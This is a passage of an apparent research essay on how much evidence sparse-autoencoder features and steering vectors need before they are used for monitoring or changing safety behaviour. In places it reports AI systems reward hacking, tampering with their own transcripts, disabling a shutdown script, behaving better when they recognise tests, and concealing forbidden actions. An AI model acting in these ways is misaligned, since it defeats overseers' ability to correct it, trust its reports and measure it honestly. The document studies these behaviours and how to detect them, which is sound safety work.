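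A sweep of about 600 completions took only half an hour on a laptop. Knowing what to look for is harder, because none of the general measures tested recovered the known switches, and a researcher can count disclaimers or the word "we" only after noticing them. A screen of 50 Qwen features, with 12,000 completions, found no other convincing switches. However, Qwen's text breaks down at the steering strengths that change its voice, so the screen doesn't show that such switches are rare.

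### The wrong sign

Steering also has a sign, and Bal found that getting it wrong can make a working feature look inert. His audit paired SAE features with known properties by cosine, ignoring the sign, because a direction and its exact opposite are equally good matches. His first steering test then always pushed in the positive direction. In one check the true match had a weight of −0.82, and the model's output passed through a ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In simplified form:

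push of +1: ReLU(−0.82 × 1) = 0

push of −1: ReLU(−0.82 × −1) = 0.82

When the property was absent, the output was already 0, so the first push appeared to have no effect. Bal found the five opposed pairs mentioned earlier, in which a feature steers a property that never activates it, only after correcting the sign. Steering with these features moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average.

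Chat models don't end in a ReLU, so a wrong sign is more likely to reverse an effect than to hide it. But a wrong sign can still hide an effect if the behaviour is already near its maximum. Gemma gave disclaimers in 97.2 per cent of answers without steering, and amplifying its disclaimer feature to +200 did not change that rate. Only suppressing the feature showed that it had an effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to predict from the baseline which sign would reveal the effects of steering several features together, and were right for one model in three.

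Keeping the sign of the cosine takes no extra work, while steering with both signs doubles the number of steered completions. Bal's tool also reports how often the feature is active when the property is present, which takes one pass through the SAE's encoder. In an ablation experiment, researchers can use that rate to tell a feature with no effect from one that was already at zero.

### Several features at once

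Testing features one at a time can miss effects that appear only when they are steered together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features, labelled for philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, while the model wrote a soup recipe, explained a car engine or described how to change a tyre. Suppressing any one feature at a strength of −500 left these answers intact. When they suppressed all three, some answers still had the layout of a recipe but were filled with invented codes such as "Vc. 100+", and the engine explanation repeated "high-pressure".

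The obvious objection is that three pushes add up to a bigger push. The combined length of three vectors of length one is

√(3 + 2 × the sum of their pairwise cosines) = √(3 + 2 × 0.328) ≈ 1.91

so suppressing all three at −500 moves the activation about as far as suppressing one at −955. The researchers therefore compared the set with a single feature and with 50 random directions, both at −1,000, and with five sets of three unrelated features at −500. A strict text search counted the invented codes.

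| Intervention | Completions with invented codes | Completions the standard detector flags | Word diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% | 0.65 |
| 50 random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% | 0.65 |
| Five unrelated sets of three | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% | 0.30 to 1.17 |

Suppressing the three features produced 7 flagged texts out of 72, compared with 6 out of 2,400 for random directions. This is strong evidence that this kind of failure depends on which directions the researchers suppress and not just on how far the activation moves. The evidence is stronger still because three of the six texts from random directions were flagged for ordinary phrases in brackets, such as "fiscal year (FY)". Some prompts were more vulnerable than others, but the difference also appears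 within the recipe prompt alone, at 4 of 12 compared with 2 of 400. However, the three features didn't cause more damage overall, as the standard detector flagged the random directions twice as often.

It is less certain that combining features matters more than how hard they are pushed. There were so few completions that the uncertainty ranges for the three features and the single feature overlap. In Llama-3.1-8B, pushing one feature as far as a set of three broke 12.5 per cent of the practical answers, compared with 20.8 per cent for the set, and reduced word diversity by the same amount. Amplifying Gemma's set broke 58.3 per cent, but pushing its top feature alone, slightly further than the set, broke 38.9 per cent.

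Testing the random directions required 2,400 completions, which would take about two hours at the speed of the laptop sweep. Searching for harmful combinations would take much longer, because 50 features can form 19,600 sets of three. A developer can realistically test the combinations a product will use, but not all the others.

### Damage that detectors miss

The standard detector in these experiments flags a completion if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or contains a run of at least 21 identical characters. Text can pass all three checks and still have almost no content. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified the three Qwen features together, the detector flagged none of the practical answers, although their word diversity had fallen to 35% of normal.

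Another common check measures how surprising the steered text is, meaning how poorly the unsteered model predicts it, and treats high surprise as a sign of broken text. Here it wrongly rejected the contemplative answers, which were 6.8 times as surprising as ordinary ones. It also wrongly accepted strings of words separated by commas, which were only 1.3 times as surprising because repetition is easy to predict. Measuring word diversity catches this repetition but can miss other broken text. One of the unrelated sets of features broke 54.2 per cent of completions, according to the standard detector, while raising diversity to 1.17. Using both measures requires no further model runs, though nobody has yet calibrated the diversity thresholds against human ratings.

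Broken text also affects the score for the behaviour itself. In *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) studied interventions that change whether a model refuses. Their judge was a language model trained to mark answers as safe or unsafe. At high intervention strengths, it marked many meaningless answers as unsafe. A person read 30 of these and found no real harmful content. The researchers therefore counted an answer only if the judge marked it unsafe and a separate check found it coherent.

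Even that was not enough for the small model Gemma-2-2B. For one strong intervention, the first judge still counted 47.7 per cent of answers as harmful, while a second judge, which checked whether each answer did what was requested, counted 0.8 per cent of the same answers. For a comparable intervention on Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 22.2 and 16.6 per cent, a tolerable disagreement. These controls take relatively little work, since a second judge needs only another pass over the saved answers and the human check covered just 101 of them. They matter just as much when the aim is to make a model safer, as the degenerate answers in Ding and colleagues' refusal tests showed.

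### What to hold equal

Researchers often argue that SAE features offer more precise control than ordinary steering vectors because they change behaviour with a smaller disturbance to the model. Testing that claim requires a fair opponent. Luo and colleagues used an ordinary refusal direction, found by difference of means, and selected SAE features that aligned with it, so that both methods had the same target. They then matched the two methods in stages:

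- Equal effect: choose strengths that change the behaviour equally often, then compare the disturbance and the loss of other abilities.
- Equal disturbance: choose strengths that change the activations by the same proportion, ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖, then compare the change in behaviour.
- Same layer: apply the ordinary vector only at the layer where the SAE works.
- Same directions: also restrict the ordinary vector to what the selected features' directions can express.

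On Gemma-2-9B, the SAE features and the ordinary vector tied in behaviour when they were matched by effect. The table shows how many percentage points more often the SAE features changed the behaviour than the ordinary vector did at equal disturbance.

| How the ordinary vector was applied | Small disturbance | Medium | Large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At every layer | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| At the SAE's layer | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
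| At the SAE's layer, restricted to the features' directions | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

The first row looks like good evidence that SAE features are precise, but the other two rows reverse the result (only the −0.6 is within the range of chance). This happens because a vector applied at every layer splits the same total disturbance across the layers, so it pushed each one only about a third to a half as hard as the single-layer version did.

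The SAE advantage remains large on two other models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-27B, but only against the weaker baseline, a vector applied at every layer. The advantage on Llama was 30 to 38 points. Changing the baseline moved the Gemma-2-9B result by 13 to 35 points, so with a fairer baseline the Llama advantage could remain or mostly disappear. The every-layer vector also hardly changed Llama's behaviour at any strength, which makes it a poor baseline for that model.

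A smaller disturbance can do more damage to a model's other abilities. Luo and colleagues steered Gemma-2-9B towards refusal until harmful answers fell to 30 per cent. This took a disturbance of about 0.24 with SAE features and 0.30 with the ordinary vector, yet the model's score on school mathematics fell by 19 points with the SAE features and by 3 with the vector.

The same-layer baseline needs no training, and the restricted baseline adds only a short matrix calculation. Most of the work is in evaluation, which used 960 prompts to test the behaviour, 3,000 general-knowledge questions and 600 mathematics problems for each setting in the main comparison.

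A comparison between two interventions can also depend on which measure of strength is matched, and no single measure is the right one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, patched fixed groups of features between sentences so that a model would choose "are" instead of "is", or the reverse. They calculated the features' values both with the SAE's own encoder and with a separate least-squares fit. On 304 new inputs to Llama-3.1-8B, the encoder's version changed the answer 175 times. When they scaled the least-squares version to the same total length, it failed to make 11 of those changes and made one that the encoder's version had not. When they instead scaled it to shift the next-word probabilities equally far, the two versions agreed on every input.

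On a small test of gender agreement, though, matching the length separately at each token gave the closest results. Matching by output also needs several trial runs for every input and relies on the same outputs that are being tested, so Zhang and colleagues treat it as a diagnostic. A comparison is more convincing if it holds under both kinds of matching.

### Random directions as controls

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so it can be too weak a control. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measured this with a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with the user regardless of the facts). They scaled every direction to change the model's next-word probabilities on neutral prompts by the same amount. The real vector then changed the sycophancy score by 4.23. They compared this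 vector with three sets of 320 controls.

| Control | Effect that 95% of controls stayed below | Controls that beat the real vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random directions | 2.35 | 0 |
| Random mixtures of the eight main directions in which activations vary | 3.84 | 0 |
| The real vector's own data with random sign flips | 4.12 | 4 |

To make the third set of comparison vectors, the researchers took the difference between the two activations in each pair of examples, reversed about half of the differences at random, and averaged them again. The real vector clearly beat the first two sets but missed the preset threshold against the third. A developer who used only ordinary random directions would have reported a clear success.

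Sign-flipped controls can also be too similar to the real vector to test it well. Suppose every pair of examples differs by exactly the same vector d. Any random mixture of +d and −d averages to a multiple of d, and after rescaling it is either the real vector or its exact opposite. Real data lie between that extreme and complete disorder. A quarter of the sign-flipped controls had a cosine above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that outperformed it had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. Failing to outperform such close copies doesn't prove the label wrong. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines, which requires no model runs. Running the controls took a lot of compute because each of the 960 directions needed a search for the right strength. With the initial 100 controls of each kind, no result could have passed their threshold.

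Random interventions can harm a model. In Gemma-2-9B, ablating 1,600 randomly chosen SAE features hardly affected refusal or the general-knowledge score, but it cut the school mathematics score from 70 to 38 per cent. An experimenter who checked only refusal and general knowledge would have missed this.

*Angular Steering* (2025) provides contrary evidence. The method controls refusal by rotating activations within a plane, and in five of six models, planes made of two random directions had little or no effect. This agrees with the Gemma result for refusal and suggests that random changes mostly leave a specific behaviour intact while damaging abilities that depend on many parts of the model.

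Random directions used as controls can still shift a specific measure. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the kind of event a model would write next in a story, and a single random direction reduced the rate of social events by 7.8 percentage points at the highest strength. Compared with that control, steering towards social events raised their rate by 33.9 points and steering away lowered it by 24.9. Compared with no steering, the rise was about 26 points and the fall about 33, so steering away looked easier than steering towards, the reverse of the first comparison. Reporting both comparisons requires only one extra set of unsteered completions, but a single random direction can't show how much the effect varies between random directions.

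### What the score counts

A steering vector can also improve a test score without affecting the judgement the test is meant to measure. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, steered models on questions about whether behaviour in a given situation is taboo, normal or expected. When they built the vectors, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. When the letters kept these meanings at test time, steering moved the answers in the intended direction by 4.63 on a log-probability scale.

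They then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. If C now stands for normal, a vector for "expected" should favour whichever letter now means expected. Across the five other assignments, the push towards the original letters stayed between 3.00 and 4.13. The push towards the intended meanings ranged from +2.18 to −0.97, and was negative in two assignments, where the vector moved answers away from its own label. On another dataset of moral judgements, however, steering mostly followed the meaning. Multiple-choice tests are common in this field (the studies of sandbagging and social bias both used them), so it is worth checking whether a vector follows the letters or their meanings. Rescoring the same questions with new letters takes little work and needs no new vector, but Gao and colleagues also found that multiple-choice and free-form answers can lead to different conclusions,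 and free-form answers need judges.

A steering experiment can also give false confidence if the steering strength is chosen on the same questions that measure success. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) avoided this by choosing each layer and strength on one set of questions, freezing them, and testing on another. In tests covering four models and seven behaviours, the vectors easily beat random, label-shuffled and output-matched controls. The gains in behaviour carried over well to the new questions, but the limits on side effects carried over less well. Of the settings that had seemed to lower the model's score by at most one percentage point on each of three ability tests, only 37.5 per cent kept their effect and stayed within that limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7 per cent did.

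Some of the failures are probably noise. Raj required the whole 95 per cent confidence interval to stay within the limit. Even if steering changes 3 in every 100 answers at random on a test of 1,500 questions, the interval extends 0.9 points below zero. Freezing the settings also uses up data, which left only 68 test questions for one behaviour. And freezing protects only the abilities someone thought to test, since some frozen settings still damaged other abilities.

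## When is a correlational label enough?

A monitor avoids most problems of steering because it doesn't change the model. It reads an activation and raises an alarm when the reading passes a threshold, so it has to predict a behaviour but not control it. In the earlier example, the internal numbers x₁ and x₂ were equal in every text. A monitor that reads x₂ predicts the output perfectly whichever formula produces it, but raising x₂ could have any effect, depending on the formula. This ambiguity makes a correlational label unsafe for steering, but it doesn't affect a monitor as long as x₁ and x₂ stay equal.

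The evidence for a monitor therefore consists mainly of its sensitivity (the share of real cases it catches) and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases it flags). A developer can measure both on held-out cases, which played no part in building the monitor or choosing its threshold. The precision of these estimates depends on the number of cases. A monitor that flags none of 300 harmless cases may still have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, since a monitor with that rate would flag none of them about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An AUROC doesn't give either rate at the threshold the monitor uses, because it summarises performance across all possible thresholds.

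Held-out cases of the same kind also can't show whether the correlation will hold in a new setting. If part of the triage probe's score came from one physician's writing style, the probe would do worse on hazards that patients describe in their own words. Training a model to avoid alarms can also break the correlation, because the model can learn to keep x₂ low while x₁ still produces the behaviour. Steering along the direction that a monitor reads can make the monitor unreliable too, because the reading falls whether or not the behaviour changes. These changes should be less likely to break a monitor that reads a signal the behaviour depends on. Causal evidence can therefore make a monitor more trustworthy, even though a monitor can pass every test of prediction without it.

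### Review and steering when the behaviour is rare

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors the company's internal traffic so that people can step in before an incident escalates. Activation probes form the first layer, called layer 0, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and uses red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. A probe could do well in all of these tests even if its direction had no effect on the model's behaviour.

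Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows why a probe needs other checks behind it. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases. Among 100,000 cases, 100 contain the behaviour and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless cases. The share of alarms that are right is

(s × p) / (s × p + a × (1 − p)) = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7 per cent

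where s is the sensitivity, a the false-alarm rate and p the base rate, meaning how common the behaviour is. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates.

| Base rate | Correct alarms per 100,000 cases | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

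In use, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, more than nine in ten of this detector's alarms would be false. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of good and bad cases would get the result in the first row and might expect nearly every alarm to be right.

Nine per cent can be quite good for triggering a review. The reviewer reads 1,094 cases instead of 100,000 and still sees 95 of the 100 real ones. If a second check confirms 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly confirms 2 per cent of the false alarms, about 86 real cases and 20 false ones remain, so roughly four in five are real. This assumes that the two checks make their mistakes independently. If the same cases mislead both the reviewer and the probe, the review will remove fewer false alarms. A false alarm here takes some reading time but does not change the model's answer.

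If each alarm automatically triggered steering, the developer would steer more than ten harmless cases for every real one. Ding and colleagues' combined method changed 26.4 per cent of outputs on harmless requests when they applied it to every prompt. At a similar rate, steering on the 999 false alarms would alter about 264 answers, while steering on the real cases would correct at most 95. That is still far better than steering all 100,000 cases, and someone trying to prevent a catastrophic act might accept it. But they would first need to know that the steering prevents the act, which they can't learn from the detector's error rates. The detector of invented places, for example, made no errors, yet steering with its direction made refusals rarer.

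### Probes for cheating

When a behaviour is common, even a rough detector's alarms are mostly right. One such behaviour is reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the intended task, for example by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) found it in 50 to 96 per cent of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three benchmarks for AI agents. The examples range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a memorised solution. At a base rate of 50 per cent, 99 per cent of the alarms from the invented detector above would be correct. If developers used such alarms to make hacking rare, that share would fall even though the detector hadn't changed.

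Goodfire gives two reasons for looking inside the model: having a second language model read everything is slow and expensive, and models can conceal what they do. For example, agents involved in a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The researchers found their signal by difference of means on simple synthetic code examples and built probes to detect it. These probes caught some hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed, and they generalised well beyond their training data.

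Goodfire looked at which passages of internet text activated the direction most, to argue that the signal is a real concept and not a spurious correlation. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers that are fast only during speed tests. Another described a system that turned aerial photographs into street maps and back, and cheated by hiding information in a faint signal.

Top examples alone are weak evidence, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators found patterns for most random directions too. Here, though, the researchers knew in advance which pattern to expect. A random direction may well have some theme, but that theme is very unlikely to be gaming a measure. The passages are also ordinary prose, while the direction came from code, so the direction is unlikely to track only a programming habit in the synthetic examples.

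The argument doesn't show whether the direction tracks the topic of cheating or the act. Goodfire found the signal in models that were themselves hacking, whereas the hypothetical "deception" feature detected only stories about liars. But those models often reason openly about hidden tests, and a detector for the topic would also be active on that reasoning. Cases where the model cheats without writing about it are the most informative, so the hacking that the other monitors missed is better evidence than the internet passages. The signal could still be a by-product of the decision to cheat. That would be acceptable for a monitor, but the passages give no reason to expect that suppressing the direction would make a model do the task honestly.

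Goodfire's proposed responses mostly avoid that step. Developers could pause a run that is going wrong, or use the alarms to find broken environments and impossible tasks that encourage cheating, then repair them before training continues. They can check whether a task is impossible without trusting the probe.

### Putting activations into words

The labels discussed so far belong to a direction or feature and stay the same on every text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead writes a new description for each activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two modified copies of the model they are studying. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and produces an activation ĥ. Training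 makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible. They report the result as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation and E is the average over activations. Always guessing h̄ would score 0 and a perfect reconstruction 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The text is readable mostly because of a first stage of training on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, and a penalty for drifting too far during later training. The finished texts often contain made-up details. For a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, one explanation quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. False claims about the prompt stayed about as frequent throughout training even as the reconstruction improved, so, as with auto-labels, a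 better score didn't make individual claims more reliable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. When they deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. These results all concern claims about the prompt, which anyone can check by reading it. Claims about what the model suspects or intends can't be checked this way, and an NLA that produces made-up quotations might also produce made-up motives, so the researchers checked their audit findings by other methods.

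Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the answer began, as though the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The team suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with answers still in the original language. In another case, the model gave 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492. The explanations suggested that it was using an answer it had already computed, and a gradient-based analysis of SAE features pointed to the same cause.

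A third check was an intervention on a model whose system prompt rewarded even numbers. When the user asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at one token, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered with the difference between the results. This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. An earlier edit had changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the model's plan for a rhyme, which worked about half the time but might simply have promoted the word "mouse". The reward edit contains no number, so it is better evidence that the explanation described something the model was using.

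Evaluation awareness was harder to check, because nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should affect the belief, and the NLA's measurements moved as expected. For example, making a scenario more realistic lowered them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16 per cent of runs in a test of destructive coding, where the model never voiced suspicion, and in under 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. The team counted a transcript if any one of 50 sampled explanations showed awareness, which makes the low figure for ordinary conversations more impressive. However, the NLA flagged two of 50 internal coding transcripts, and both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the measure may sometimes detect the topic instead of the belief.

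An unproven description can still be useful if it helps investigators decide where to look. In one exercise, trainers gave a model a hidden motive. Automated auditors with an NLA found it in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with under 3 per cent for auditors without an NLA. NLAs are less suited to routine monitoring because they write hundreds of tokens about each activation, which Anthropic considers impractical for every token of a long transcript.

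### Results or mechanisms?

Some researchers would accept a correlational label for interventions as well as monitors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now judges a method by its results on a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that stands in for the problem they care about in future ones. On this view, an intervention that passes a good test may not need a correct explanation.

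Nanda and colleagues' main example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which checked whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. When the auditors subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misbehaviour rose from 0 to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better despite years of work on them. Nanda and colleagues conclude that the auditors' very incomplete understanding of the model's internals was enough.

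They also consider it stronger evidence to show that a vector made from evaluation-related prompts increases blackmail than to show that an SAE feature has a causal effect and that its top examples suggest evaluation awareness. The first finding doesn't depend on anyone having named a feature correctly.

The same example shows why the choice of test matters. Several vectors stopped the model from voicing its suspicions but did not lead it to blackmail, so a developer who measured only voiced suspicion couldn't have told them apart from the vector that did lead to blackmail. Choosing the vector that produced the most blackmail would also have been unsound, because it would have biased the blackmail rate that the audit was trying to measure. Nanda and colleagues say the main difficulty is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from a side effect. They also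 warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, yet miss strategic deception.

If an intervention passes 3,000 test conversations without a failure, its failure rate on conversations of that kind is probably below 0.1 per cent. The test doesn't show how often it would fail on other kinds of conversation or on the next model. This is a reason to look for mechanisms, because someone who knows how an intervention works knows which conditions its effect depends on, and so has a basis for predicting whether it will work in untested cases.

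The harm-pressure study was a small test of this idea. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues used their proposed mechanism to correctly predict the effect of making the wrong option look harmful, but another prediction didn't hold reliably. An incomplete mechanism can help people predict what will happen in new conditions, but they still have to test those predictions. Goel, Kauvar and Turner used later connections to predict which features would steer, and these also helped only modestly.

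Nanda and colleagues tested a version of the extrapolation argument. They expected a classifier built from a few interpretable SAE features to generalise better than an ordinary probe to unfamiliar settings, but it mostly didn't. This is evidence against relying on today's features for extrapolation, though it doesn't show how well a more complete account of a model would do.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection, that judging research by results will drive out research aimed at understanding. Interpretability work is expensive but has to compete with methods that never look inside the model, so only projects that beat those methods survive, regardless of what they explain. The critique calls NLAs a failure on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to an explanation and the verbalizer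 can hallucinate the thoughts it is meant to reveal. One reader of the DeepMind post added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its expected payoff. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

The pragmatists still use explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Nanda and colleagues read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which of two instructions took priority. They predicted that a clearer prompt would solve the problem, and the model always complied when given one. Their explanation let them predict the effect of an untried prompt without describing any of the model's internal components. Researchers still disagree about how often this kind of explanation will be enough.

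Correlational labels may be enough in fewer cases as models reveal less of their reasoning in writing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this trend as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities. The team's main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and Amodei, the company's chief executive, had hoped to reach that understanding before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that the team was now concentrating on work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitors that read activations more urgent.

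Another reason Lindsey gives is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know why. The team therefore plans to both monitor for bad behaviour and trace its root causes, and it is continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. For monitoring, the team can use any signal that reliably accompanies misbehaviour. Investigators can start from the same signal, but to establish a cause they have to change something and see whether the misbehaviour stops.

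## What evidence should be required before a feature is used to change safety behaviour?

It makes sense to require more evidence for a feature label when a mistake could do more harm. A wrong label in a list of hypotheses wastes some of a researcher's time, but the same mistake in a released model can harm users, and nobody can recall every copy once people have downloaded the weights. Sharkey and colleagues already suggest that some goals need only a shallow description of a model's components while others need a detailed one, but they don't turn this into requirements for particular uses.

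The standard below sets out the evidence required for five uses of a feature, ordered by how much harm a mistake could do. It draws on other people's experiments and proposals, but the combination is new and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Use of the feature | Cost of a mistake | Evidence required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suggesting hypotheses | Wasted research time | A label that predicts the feature's activity better than a rule that ignores the label |
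| Flagging cases for review | Missed cases and wasted reading | Sensitivity and false-alarm rate on held-out cases, at the threshold and base rate expected in use |
| Steering inside a test or audit | A false conclusion about the model | The effect of the exact intervention planned, over a full range of strengths, with matched random controls and a check that the output is coherent |
| Steering a deployed model | Harm to users | Everything required for an audit, plus a better result than prompting or fine-tuning, off-target tests, realistic settings, joint tests of features that can substitute for one another, new tests after any retraining, and a fallback |
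| Permanently editing weights | Harm that persists in every copy | Everything required for deployed steering, measured on the edited model, plus attempts to bring the old behaviour back |

The last three rows leave out the evidence for flagging because a feature can change a behaviour without detecting it. Arad and colleagues found this with features that had high output scores and input scores near zero. A developer who steers with a feature needs detection evidence only if they also use the feature to decide when to steer.

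### Hypotheses and flags

An auto-label with a decent score is enough to put a feature on a list of candidates, but not to choose among them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) found several features in one layer with nearly identical coffee labels, and a feature labelled for tennis that made the model write about other sports.

Sharkey and colleagues give a good reason to accept a correlational label for flagging. Features that merely recognise deception may be hard to separate from mechanisms that cause it, but a method that flags both will still catch the mechanisms. The developer then needs to know the method's false positive and false negative rates, as for any monitor.

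A flag that does not fire supports only a narrow claim. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recommends stating how much of the model an analysis covered. For example, an auditor could write that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, but not that the model has no such circuit.

### Steering inside a test or audit

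When an auditor steers a model to learn about it, the main risk is a wrong conclusion. The auditor should test the exact intervention planned, because Hase and colleagues found that evidence from one kind of intervention may reveal little about another. The gradient method of Guo and colleagues can screen candidates with little compute, but the auditor still has to run the intervention. The auditor should also test a full range of strengths with both signs, based on the steering grid of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, and check coherence with a second judge, based on the work of Luo and colleagues.

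The evidence should include a comparison with random features. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature reduced refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Without that comparison, a researcher who saw the same drop after steering with a feature labelled "compliance" could easily have taken it as evidence that the label was right. In other experiments, random directions barely changed refusal, so the effect of random steering has to be measured for each model and steering strength.

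Audits that use multiple-choice questions need further checks. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends applying the vector to tasks on which the model already scores at least 95 per cent. If accuracy collapses there, the vector is probably pushing the model towards a particular answer label rather than improving its reasoning. The paper also recommends comparing steering with simply raising the logit of the desired label. If the two do equally well, steering has added nothing beyond what raising the logit does.

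An auditor needs stronger evidence to say what a component does than to say what happened when it was changed. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that attention heads can matter to a behaviour, carry decodable information about it and pass an ablation-reversal test without having the role their name suggests.

### Steering a deployed model

Developers can usually change a deployed model's behaviour by writing an instruction or training the model further. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, therefore ask whether steering with SAE features improves refusal more than a targeted prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning does. They say that comparing interpretability methods only with each other is "grading on a curve". If an instruction works as well as steering, it is the better choice because it is easier to read,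 change and remove.

Orgad and colleagues also require that the intervention preserve unrelated abilities and that researchers test it in realistic settings. Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors often work less well on tasks that are related to, but different from, those used to build them. The target refusal feature in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* did better than the alternatives on every test set, but its refusal rate was noticeably lower on WildGuard than on the others, so a single test set would have made it look more or less effective than it was. The developer should also choose the steering strength using one set of conversations and measure success on another, as Raj did.

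Features should be tested together because they can substitute for one another, and suppressing several at once can cause damage that no single-feature test reveals, as in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's soup recipes. The tests should cover the combinations the product will use and each feature's closest substitutes.

The fallback requirement comes from Barez and colleagues, who point out that a steering vector can stop working without raising an error, letting the old behaviour return. They recommend tracking performance on live data, adding safeguards that don't depend on the model's internals, and switching to conservative responses when a safeguard drifts. For instance, a developer could run a fixed set of prompts every day with and without steering, and pass the affected requests to a person if the answers no longer differ as they should.

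Retraining can also invalidate earlier evidence about a feature. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found that substantial fine-tuning disrupted some SAE features even though the model's raw activations stayed closely aligned. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, changed the basis of the representation as well as how active the features were. Similar activations are therefore not enough to show that old results hold for a new version. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to the documented arguments that a system is safe, lists recency among the qualities of good evidence and calls for operational data traceable to a system version. Steering results should also be recent and traceable to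 the version tested.

### Editing the weights

Evidence from steering doesn't show that a weight edit will work, so the developer has to repeat the tests on the edited model. An edit may also only hide the old behaviour, as in Shone and Dunlap's unlearning tests, so the developer should try to recover it by retraining on a few examples or restoring a few neurons.

Sharkey and colleagues expect changing a piece of knowledge or an ability to be harder than deleting it, because changing it requires isolating the mechanism responsible, which may overlap with others. They conclude that editing will need strong descriptions of what components do. If a developer keeps the weights private and has a backup, an edit is almost as easy to reverse as steering, so editing and steering carry a similar risk. The strictest requirements apply to edits to weights that other people will copy.

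### How many clean tests are enough?

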